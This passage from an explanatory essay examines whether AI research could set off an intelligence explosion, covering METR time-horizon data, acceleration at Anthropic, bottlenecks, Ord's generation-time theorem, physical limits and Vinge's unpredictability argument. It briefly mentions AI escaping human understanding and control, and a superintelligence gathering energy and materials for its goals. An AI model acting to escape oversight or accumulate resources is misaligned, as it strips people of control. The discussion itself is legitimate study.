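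Li and colleagues also replace the smooth curve with improvements that arrive at random, at a rate that rises with software quality. If r is above 1, the formula still reaches infinity, but the date becomes a probability distribution whose width depends on the size of the improvements. They then ask how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see, without missing any, to tell this process from steady exponential growth with 95% confidence.

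| Size of each improvement | Average time to blow-up | Middle 90% of outcomes | Improvements needed to detect it | Average time left at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 10 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 1.7 months |

If progress comes in a few large steps, evidence of a blow-up appears only shortly before it happens. Real observers would have even less warning, because they rely on benchmark scores and product releases, and companies keep many improvements secret.

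### Time horizons and the S-curve test

The best-known evidence on AI's ability to do research comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

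A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours, or that it can do any two-hour task. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) now estimate the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025. A shrinking doubling time means growth is faster than exponential, although the tasks also changed.

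Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proposed an S-curve instead. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's measurements of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to a model that OpenAI released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, and its average squared error was about a twelfth of that of METR's exponential. This comparison is biased towards the S-curve, which has an extra parameter. METR had also fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, while the squared errors depend mostly on the few longest horizons. Ge and colleagues said they were testing how fragile the exponential forecast was, not making their own forecast.

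The S-curve can be checked against later models. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its turning point, and GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of just over two hours, so the ceiling could hardly be above five hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the S-curve paper. The interval around that figure runs from 5 to 66 hours, so even its lower end is at the ceiling, and the 27 hours of November 2026 is far above it.

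Ge and colleagues also fitted a second model, which treats an AI system's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for basic skill and one for step-by-step reasoning. It put the turning point for reasoning in June 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid growth five months later. The model's prediction that growth will slow if no new technique replaces the current one remains reasonable. METR rejects a logistic fit because data from before the turning point are consistent with almost any ceiling.

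### How far the tests match real research

Time horizons measure performance on well-defined tasks that a computer can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that many of the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR accepts the first point. Its tasks come with clear instructions and need no background knowledge, and it found that models do much worse when people judge the whole result.

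OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents were therefore more likely to finish a four-to-eight-hour task in October than a two-to-four-hour task in March, so the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. But the tasks they complete about half the time take a person around three hours, compared with 27 hours in METR's estimate.

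Naam argues from such records in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart are far too fast and that the gap is growing. He points out that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted. If the gap stayed at a factor of nine, AI that can do real research would arrive only about a year later than forecast, at the current doubling time. If the gap keeps growing, the delay could be much longer.

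The gap also depends on the task. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

### Signs of faster progress inside AI companies

Controlled trials of AI's effect on programmers have produced less dramatic results than the benchmarks. METR (2026) found that in early 2025 AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer to complete tasks. The developers' own estimates of how AI affected their speed were unreliable. When METR repeated the trial later that year, developers from the original group were 18% faster with AI and new recruits were 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. These later results probably understate the benefit, because some developers avoided tasks they did not want to do without AI.

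According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The reported share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

About two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times.

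The main published evidence is an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes all developers' models. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

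METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but they could not easily explain why it lasted a year. METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its warning that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

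This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but it does not show that r is above 1. Over the period METR examined, machines took over a growing share of the work, which would raise the pace of progress even if r were 0.5. In that case, the rise would end once no work was left to hand over, and progress would then slow. If r is above 1, progress keeps speeding up after that point with no extra people or computers. Chan and colleagues think the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for this, but are probably approaching it.

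### Open-ended research and mathematical proof

If AI is to do all the research, it must also choose good problems and invent new methods. In a few cases, researchers have directly tested whether it can.

Chan and colleagues describe an automated pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. In some situations, models have also been better than experts at predicting which research ideas would work. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

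The models did worse on METR's November tests of judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In another of these tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks call for judgement that no program can check, and METR found that models were weaker at such work than at coding.

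Mathematics shows how far AI can go when a computer can check its answers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. Li and colleagues report that these fell into 372 families of related results. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Claude later cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

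The proofs show that AI can do more than recombine what people have already worked out. They are weaker evidence about AI research, because a mathematician usually starts from a precise statement and a proof checker can determine within hours or days whether an argument works. Developers train models on such problems by rewarding success. Some parts of AI research are also easy to score, such as making a program run faster or a model learn from less data. Choosing a research direction is harder to score, since it may take months to learn whether the choice was right.

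The disagreement is about how much AI research can be broken into checkable pieces. Chan and colleagues are fairly optimistic, because agents can change a system, test it and see at once whether it improved. METR's results suggest that success on checkable tasks does not yet carry over to work where someone has to judge the result.

### Tasks that stay slow

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, sets out the best-known objection to explosive growth. If an activity consists of tasks that cannot replace one another, the tasks that are hardest to improve determine how fast the whole activity can grow. In their model, output can approach infinity in a finite time if machines do every task, but growth can stay ordinary if people still do a few essential tasks.

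If machines take over a share a of research work and do it s times as fast, while people do the rest at the old speed, the research takes a/s + (1 − a) of the time it took before. It therefore speeds up by a factor of 1/(a/s + 1 − a).

| Share of work that machines do | Speed-up if machines are 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
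| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In a discussion of Anthropic's gains from AI, Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and nothing can substitute for that work, faster coding can at most double their output. He adds that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

The table also shows that an explosion, meaning a speed-up that grows without limit, requires the human share to keep shrinking towards zero. Machines would have to take over the last tasks as quickly as they speed up the others. Chan and colleagues cite work by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues, who modelled research on both software and chips and found that automation can overcome such bottlenecks if it spreads fast enough. No one has measured which tasks will be last or how long they will take.

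Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti applied the argument to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They estimated how much machines had contributed to US growth, then built a model in which automation spreads through both production and research. In their model, growth accelerates over the next 75 years, but so slowly that output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would otherwise have been. They based the pace of automation on history, so the result depends on AI spreading no faster than earlier machines did. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that it is spreading much faster in at least one field.

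### Experiments and computing power

Software research also needs experiments, and experiments need computers. The research equation leaves them out.

Suppose a company has enough computers to test ten ideas a month at the size of its largest model. If its software becomes twice as efficient, each of those tests needs half as much computing. But the company can now train a stronger model on the same computers, and if ideas have to be tested at that new scale, each test again takes a tenth of its monthly capacity. The company can still run only ten tests a month, however many AI researchers are available to think of ideas. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software-only explosion cannot happen if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models.

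It is unclear whether researchers have to test new methods on large models. They can sometimes predict how a method will perform in a large model from tests on small ones, and better theory could make such predictions more reliable. Small tests can also mislead, because some methods help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gives much larger gains when training uses a lot of computing than when it uses little.

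AI companies have been buying more computers every year, so a twofold acceleration in a company's progress does not show whether AI research could speed itself up with a fixed number of computers. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, but steady growth in compute may still have been necessary for it.

Training data may also run short. Chan and colleagues expect that from 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Models can generate their own training data where a computer can check their answers, but biology and many other sciences still need results from the physical world, which are slow to obtain. Long training runs delay every round of improvement, and Li and colleagues show that any fixed delay would stop their formula from reaching infinity.

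### Thorstad's objection to the growth premises

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis depends on growth assumptions its defenders have not justified. He thinks such a large claim needs strong evidence, and that evidence from other fields mostly points towards slower growth. Ideas get harder to find, and some parts of research are difficult to automate.

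Both points are compatible with an explosion. The equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β, and growth is still explosive if extra research labour more than compensates. The dispute is therefore about whether λ is greater than β. The evidence from Ho and Whitfill slightly favours an r above 1, but it is too weak to meet the burden of proof that Thorstad sets.

His most distinctive objection is that intelligence may not grow in proportion to the resources behind it. He notes that in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance. If each doubling of resources adds the same small amount of ability, an intelligence explosion would need resources to grow faster than exponentially just for ability to grow faster than linearly.

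One reply is that the result depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each 400-point gain multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten. A rating that rises in a straight line therefore means odds that rise exponentially, and nothing in the data shows which scale is right for intelligence.

A better reply is that a software explosion does not need each AI to become much cleverer. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so the gains can come from having more of them. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest where numbers cannot replace quality. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many mediocre researchers may not be able to do what one outstanding researcher can. They treat this as a possible reason for a higher r, since more capable systems would then contribute more than the equation assumes. It could also mean a lower r, if ability becomes much harder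 to increase.

The AI researcher François Chollet has raised a similar doubt. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists him among the critics who expect diminishing returns to prevent a rapid escape from human understanding and control. Since Thorstad wrote in 2024, one leading company has roughly doubled its pace, which makes the mechanism more plausible, but his demand for evidence that it can sustain itself still applies.

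### From AI companies to the wider economy

Faster AI research would support premise (2) only if it also sped up technological change outside AI companies. There is little sign of this so far in US output per hour, which grew more slowly in 2025 than it did on average between 1920 and 1970.

Slow growth in the wider economy is only weak evidence against a future explosion, because the loop could begin inside a few companies whose research is a tiny part of national output. The slow tasks that Jones and Tonetti describe would then limit how fast the gains spread. Chan and colleagues point out that even AI that surpassed people in every science would have to wait for laboratory experiments, new supply chains and regulators.

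## Whether the curve can become vertical

Premise (3) is that the curve of change becomes vertical, or so steep that the difference doesn't matter in practice. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, worked out how this could happen in computing. He noted that the cost of computing halved about every four years and assumed that the pace depended on the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years. The same money would then buy more artificial scientists, and the cost would fall faster still.

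Solomonoff's equations reach infinity whatever the budget. This takes 4.6 years if each year's spending could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists. It takes about 11 years with a tenth of that budget and 21.5 years with a hundredth. Solomonoff expected hardware to be cheap enough for the process to start in about 2025, which would put the infinity around 2036 on the middle budget.

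In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives a simpler version. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. Researchers who run on the new computers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. On this schedule, the tenth doubling takes a day and a half, the twentieth takes two minutes and the thirtieth takes about a tenth of a second. In each of those intervals, someone would have to design a faster chip, manufacture it and install it.

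Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real one. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, explains why modellers use it anyway. People disagree about how to measure machine intelligence and so about when it will exceed ours, but a curve that passes every level must pass the human one, wherever that is. The infinity therefore stands for a change of regime. In Kendiukhov's illustration, machines that start at a hundredth of human intelligence take about ten years to match it and only 2.2 more to reach infinity, a period that would have to contain infinitely many rounds of redesign.

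### Ord's theorem on generation time

The research equation behind most models of an intelligence explosion assumes that each improvement speeds up research immediately. Real feedback comes in rounds, as when a company trains a model that then helps to build its successor. Short rounds can be ignored, as when a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker and the howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. But rounds of AI development can last months or years.

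Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Let Tₙ be the generation time of round n, and let ΔAₙ be the amount by which that round raises capability, A. He proves that A reaches infinity on a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

If the durations have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If the durations have a finite total and the gains do not, A passes every level before that total time has elapsed.

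Neither condition can make up for the other. In Ord's first example, successive rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each multiplies A by 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, A is 2 after one round, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years in, it has 620 digits. The curve still has no vertical asymptote, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. In his second example, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, so the durations shrink very slightly faster, and it adds only 1/n to A. Both conditions hold, so A reaches infinity after about 100 years. It is only about 70 after 50 years, and it passes 1,000 less than two days before it becomes infinite.

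These examples also show that an asymptote is a poor guide to how disruptive a change would be. People living through Ord's first example would see far more upheaval than people living through the first 99 years of his second.

### Why a minimum generation time rules out an asymptote

If every round takes at least some fixed time, the first condition fails, however large the gains are. For example, if dA/dt = A², with time in months and A starting at 1, A reaches infinity after one month. If the same rule is applied in monthly rounds, each adding the square of the current value, A is 2 after one month, then 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 10.7 trillion. This growth is doubly exponential, but A is finite at every date.

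Doubling times can shrink towards zero without producing a vertical asymptote. In the sixth month of this example, A doubles about every 1.4 days on average, although each round still takes a full month. The shrinking doubling time of METR's time horizons therefore does not show that growth is approaching an asymptote. Ord makes the same point about a system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), which has no asymptote.

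Li and colleagues found a similar effect in the equation that gave them a blow-up after about 17 months. They added a fixed three-month delay before an improvement in software raises how much research AI can do, as might happen if each model took three months to train and deploy. Growth in any three-month period then depends on the software of three months earlier, which is finite, so A cannot reach infinity however high the returns ratio is. With their central estimate of r, 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A system that had become a thousand times better would be about a million times better 6.4 months later, and a trillion times better 6.4 months after that.

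Their proof assumes that all the feedback passes through the delay, so it does not cover a system that also has an instantaneous loop. Some loops are already nearly instantaneous. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the program that organises its work, in seconds. Ord thinks such loops would soon run out of gains if the underlying model stayed the same, since a scaffold is a small part of what makes a system good at research. Better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades. According to Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, software has the shortest delays, and chip production has the longest because it needs new factories. AI could shorten all these delays, but it is hard to see how any could reach zero.

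The asymptote could also disappear if a growing share of AI labour went to work other than improving AI, such as safety research or curing diseases. Li and colleagues calculated that growth would be only exponential if that share reached 47% when AI was ten times as capable as now and 85% when it was a thousand times as capable. A constant share would delay the asymptote but not prevent it.

Ord's conditions apply to every round, including future ones, so no measurement over a limited period can show that an asymptote is coming. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) propose in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* that companies track how quickly improvement rises with capability and treat a more than proportional rise as a warning. This is sensible, but by Ord's argument it cannot prove either outcome, because returns that are above the threshold this year may fall below it later,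 or the reverse.

### Kurzweil's objection to infinity

Kurzweil, who did more than anyone to popularise the word "singularity", rejected the asymptote in a 2003 discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec had published a simple model with an asymptote in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that computer speed V rises exponentially with the world's knowledge W, so V = e^W. If people add to knowledge at a constant rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = e^W. Starting from W = 0, this gives V = 1/(1 − t), a hyperbola that reaches infinity at t = 1.

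Kurzweil preferred dA/dt = kA·log A. Ord reaches the same form by assuming that A is the number of AI researchers and that each researcher's productivity rises slowly as their number grows, in proportion to log A. The time such a curve takes to reach infinity is the sum of the times it spends on each small step, and each of those is the size of the step divided by the speed of growth at that level. For this equation the sum is infinite, so A never reaches infinity in finite time. It grows doubly exponentially, a pattern Kurzweil thought he could already see in the long-run data.

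Raising log A to the power 1.01 instead of 1 is enough to give the curve a vertical asymptote, although the two growth rates differ by less than 3% at A = 1,000,000. Nobody can measure research productivity that precisely, so data on computing cannot show that Kurzweil's equation is right and Moravec's wrong.

Kurzweil's main argument against infinite growth does not depend on data. He found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". In *The Singularity Is Near* he expects growth rates to look "essentially vertical" to unenhanced humans before the middle of this century, while remaining finite. He also estimates that the universe could support about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. The argument about a finite world is sound, but it rules out all endless growth, including his own doubly exponential curve, which would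 pass 10⁹⁰ on some definite date, as would an ordinary exponential.

### Infinities that come from the measure

Some quantities can go to infinity. Suppose an AI agent gets through an hour of work without a mistake 99% of the time, and this figure rises by 0.1 percentage points a month. Its mean time between mistakes is 100 hours at the start, 200 hours after five months and 1,000 hours after nine. After ten months the agent is 100% reliable, so its mean time between mistakes is infinite. Although reliability rises in a straight line, the mean time between mistakes after t months is 1,000/(10 − t) hours, a hyperbola with a vertical asymptote at ten months.

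Ord compares this with a mistake in early work on black holes. The first mathematical description of one, from 1916, had a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from their choice of coordinates, unlike the one at the centre of the black hole, which remained when they changed coordinates.

Changing to a measure that has a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, removes an asymptote, but taking logarithms does not, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. This matters for METR's time horizon, which Ord thinks resembles a mean time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task METR tests. The system might still be poor at learning from few examples or at having original ideas, and another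 system might do the same tasks with far less computing.

Computing efficiency, the usual measure of A in models of an intelligence explosion, has a related weakness. Ord points out that even unlimited computing might not make a model good at work whose results no computer can check. People could then still be better than machines at some things after an efficiency explosion had ended.

### Ceilings on computing and on the economy

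An intelligence explosion could stop well short of any final limit. Ord lists several ceilings. Silicon chips may be far worse than the best possible computers, and neural networks far worse than the best possible algorithms. Training data may lack knowledge that people rarely put into words. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Software alone cannot improve for ever, because fixed hardware can run only a finite number of different programs.

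Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the group describes as a rough note, estimates how much room is left for AI to improve.

| Source of improvement | Possible increase in effective computing |
|---|---|
| Software | about 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | about 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production, using solar power on Earth | about 10⁵-fold |
| Chip production, using all the Sun's energy | about 10¹⁴-fold |

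The figure for chips comes from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. If one arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, the limit allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle exceed 3 × 10¹⁹.

The software figure is much less certain. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations, against about 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning. That gives a factor of 10⁵ if the two kinds of operation are equally useful. Forethought then multiplies this by between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ to account for better data and better algorithms than the brain's. The result ranges from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, and 10¹² is only the midpoint.

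Together, software, chip technology and chip production on Earth would allow a 10²³-fold increase, or about 76 doublings. Using all the Sun's energy would raise this to 10³²-fold, or about 106 doublings. These limits are far above the present level, but a process that doubles ever faster would reach them quickly.

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, makes a similar calculation for the whole economy. If it grew by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so every atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. He also cites a calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would equal the output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

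The economy can double only about 230 more times, however fast it grows. At one doubling every 35 years, it would reach that limit in about 8,000 years. At one doubling a year, it would take about 250 years at most, and at one a month about 20, so explosive growth can't last long.

*More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* considers the reply that creativity could keep improving life without using more materials. That is true up to a point, since a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. But the reply has to hold for growth by a factor of 10⁷⁰, and Karnofsky thinks such an economy would require life to change more radically than it ever has. Another reply is that a limit 8,000 years away makes no difference now. It makes little difference to forecasts for this century, but it shows that growth of a few percent a year, which seems normal to us, is temporary. Karnofsky concludes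 that growth will eventually stagnate, explode or collapse.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks that an intelligence explosion would meet a limit on speed before it met a limit on size. He describes the likely course in numbered phases:

- **Phase 0.** People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at roughly its present pace.
- **Phase 1.** AI takes over more of the work, and the generation time falls towards machine speed. Growth is faster than exponential.
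- **Phase 2.** The generation time cannot fall any further. If each round still improves the system by the same percentage, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
- **Phase 3.** Capability approaches a ceiling, and the curve flattens into an S-curve.

If each round in Phase 2 added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, capability would rise in a straight line. Ord finds the exponential version quite plausible.

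During Phase 1, a hyperbola might fit the data very well, but extending it would wrongly forecast an infinite value. In 1960, von Foerster and his co-authors made such a forecast for population.

Ord's version of Solomonoff's example shows how much the speed limit matters. Suppose each round doubles capability, the first takes two years, and each later round takes half as long as the one before until it reaches a minimum length. The table shows how long it takes to improve a million-fold (20 doublings) and a trillion-fold (40 doublings, which is how much Forethought estimates software could improve).

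| Shortest possible round | Years to a million-fold improvement | Years to a trillion-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| One week | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| One month | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Three months | 7.8 | 12.8 |
| One year | 21 | 41 |
| Every round takes two years | 40 | 80 |

If rounds have no minimum length, a ceiling at 40 doublings hardly matters, because the curve reaches it about a ten-thousandth of a second before the date when it would become infinite. The minimum length matters much more. Compared with growth without feedback, a million-fold improvement in capability takes about an eighth of the time if rounds can be as short as a month, and about half the time if they can never take less than a year. An explosion that depended on building new chip factories might look like the one-year row, while one that needed only software might look like the one-month or three-month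 row.

### How much of the thesis survives without infinity

Ord warns that his theorem gives no reason to think AI research will move at a manageable pace. If automation only made research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of AI progress each year, and many of the dangers would follow from that alone. Davidson and Houlden, whose model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes limits on software, think there is about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into a much shorter time. Three years of progress would be a large step, but far short of the near-vertical change Broderick describes.

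Solomonoff considered a hundredfold speed-up enough. He listed what science and engineering had produced in the previous hundred years, including relativity, quantum mechanics, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and large computers, and asked readers to imagine all of it arriving in a single year. Even if technology as a whole moved only ten times as fast, a 45-year career would span 450 years of change at the present pace. That would be more change than has happened since 1576, because for most of that time technology advanced more slowly than it does now.

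So the weaker half of premise (3), that the curve becomes steep enough, depends on how short the rounds can become, how far above us the ceiling is, and whether faster AI research speeds up the rest of technology, not on an asymptote. Evidence on all three is thin, and a one-year minimum for each round or a low ceiling would make the Spike more like Max More's surge.

The precise dates depend on an asymptote, because the curve then passes every level at almost the same moment and nobody has to say which level matters. Without an asymptote, a forecaster has to choose a level, and the date depends heavily on that choice and on the shortest possible round. In the table, a million-fold improvement comes anywhere from 4 to 21 years after the feedback begins.

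The distance to Broderick's looming wall also changes. A horizon three doublings ahead is six years away when each doubling takes two years, but three months away once each takes a month. It then stays three months away until growth slows.

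## Whether anything can be predicted beyond superhuman intelligence

Vinge supports premise (4), that nobody can foresee what follows, by arguing that minds better than ours would be making the changes. Fast change also limits how far ahead people can see, but his argument does not depend on speed.

### Vinge's argument

Vinge encountered the problem while writing fiction. The hero of one of his early stories is a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence, and he wanted to write a sequel about the first person with an amplified mind, but never did. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's account, in which a straightforward extrapolation of technology had tipped him "over an abyss".

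In a 1983 magazine column, Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He said that a writer who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge argues that animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which tests every variation in the real world. People can ask "what if" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would make the future as different from our past as we are from other animals. They would produce the next inventions, and soon the next minds, so a model based on what human inventors have done would no longer apply. Vinge concludes that "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He has "only analogies"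 for the months after such machines appear, and he chooses the rise of humankind.

A black hole is a weaker analogy for total ignorance about the future than it seems. The Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity* distinguishes the event horizon, past which no light can return, from the singularity at the centre, where Stephen Hawking said our ability to predict would break down. Astronomers can still work out a black hole's mass from the orbits of the stars around it, and general relativity describes what happens to a falling object past the horizon until it nears the centre.

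### Three strengths of the claim

"Unpredictable" could mean any of these:

- **No detailed forecast.** Nobody can foresee which inventions will come, or when.
- **No general forecast.** Nobody can foresee even what kind of world it will be, for instance whether one mind or billions will run it, and whether they will trade, fight or spread into space.
- **No known constraint.** Nobody can name anything that the new minds will be unable to do or certain to do.

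Vinge's wording has varied across all three claims. The writer Kevin Kelly, in a passage reproduced by Elon University, quotes him as saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In his 2005 slides, Vinge says only that what lies beyond is "less knowable/predictable than before". The lack of detailed forecasts is not new, since nobody in 1900 could have described the internet. The Spike's argument depends on at least the claim about general forecasts, because the wall Broderick describes is supposed to hide more than details.

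### Predicting a chess master

The usual argument for unpredictability, as LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* puts it, is that if you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of its moves could play as well as it did by making the moves they predicted. Its programmers had to give up that ability in order to build a machine that played better than they did.

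This is correct, but it only rules out predicting every move. A beginner can predict Deep Blue's move when it has just one legal option. The argument also leaves open whether someone can predict the game's result.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences) that one can sometimes predict the outcome of intelligent action without predicting the actions themselves. He is too weak a chess player to guess a different next move for Kasparov than for an ordinary grandmaster, yet he expects Kasparov to win. When a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he cannot predict any of the turns but is confident that they will arrive.

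LessWrong gives the example of an imaginary machine that chooses its moves at random, using exactly the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's moves. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random one. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect there is a good reason for it that you missed, whereas you assume the same move by the random machine is a blunder. Your forecast of each move on its own therefore leaves out something you know, which is that Deep Blue is good at winning.

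Even if we can predict that Kasparov will win a chess game, we can predict almost nothing about where the pieces will end up, because he could win in an enormous number of final positions. We can also predict the win only because we know he is trying to win. If nobody knows what a superintelligence wants, the prediction that it will get what it wants is compatible with nearly any world.

Bostrom's proposal to predict the future from the machine's values would fill part of this gap. He suggested listing the values that influential people are likely to hold when someone builds the first superintelligence, then working out what world each value would lead to, which would produce a short list of possible worlds. He acknowledged that the makers might give the machine the wrong values by mistake, and that it might be hard to calculate which arrangement of matter best serves a given value.

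Some forecasts about a superintelligence do not require knowing its goal. LessWrong gives the example of a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could recognise that it moves energy efficiently without knowing what the energy is for. Since energy and materials help with most goals, it is reasonable to expect a superintelligence to collect them. This forecast describes the general kind of world that would result, but it would be wrong for a machine that could achieve a modest goal with what it already had.

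### Hanson's exchange with Vinge

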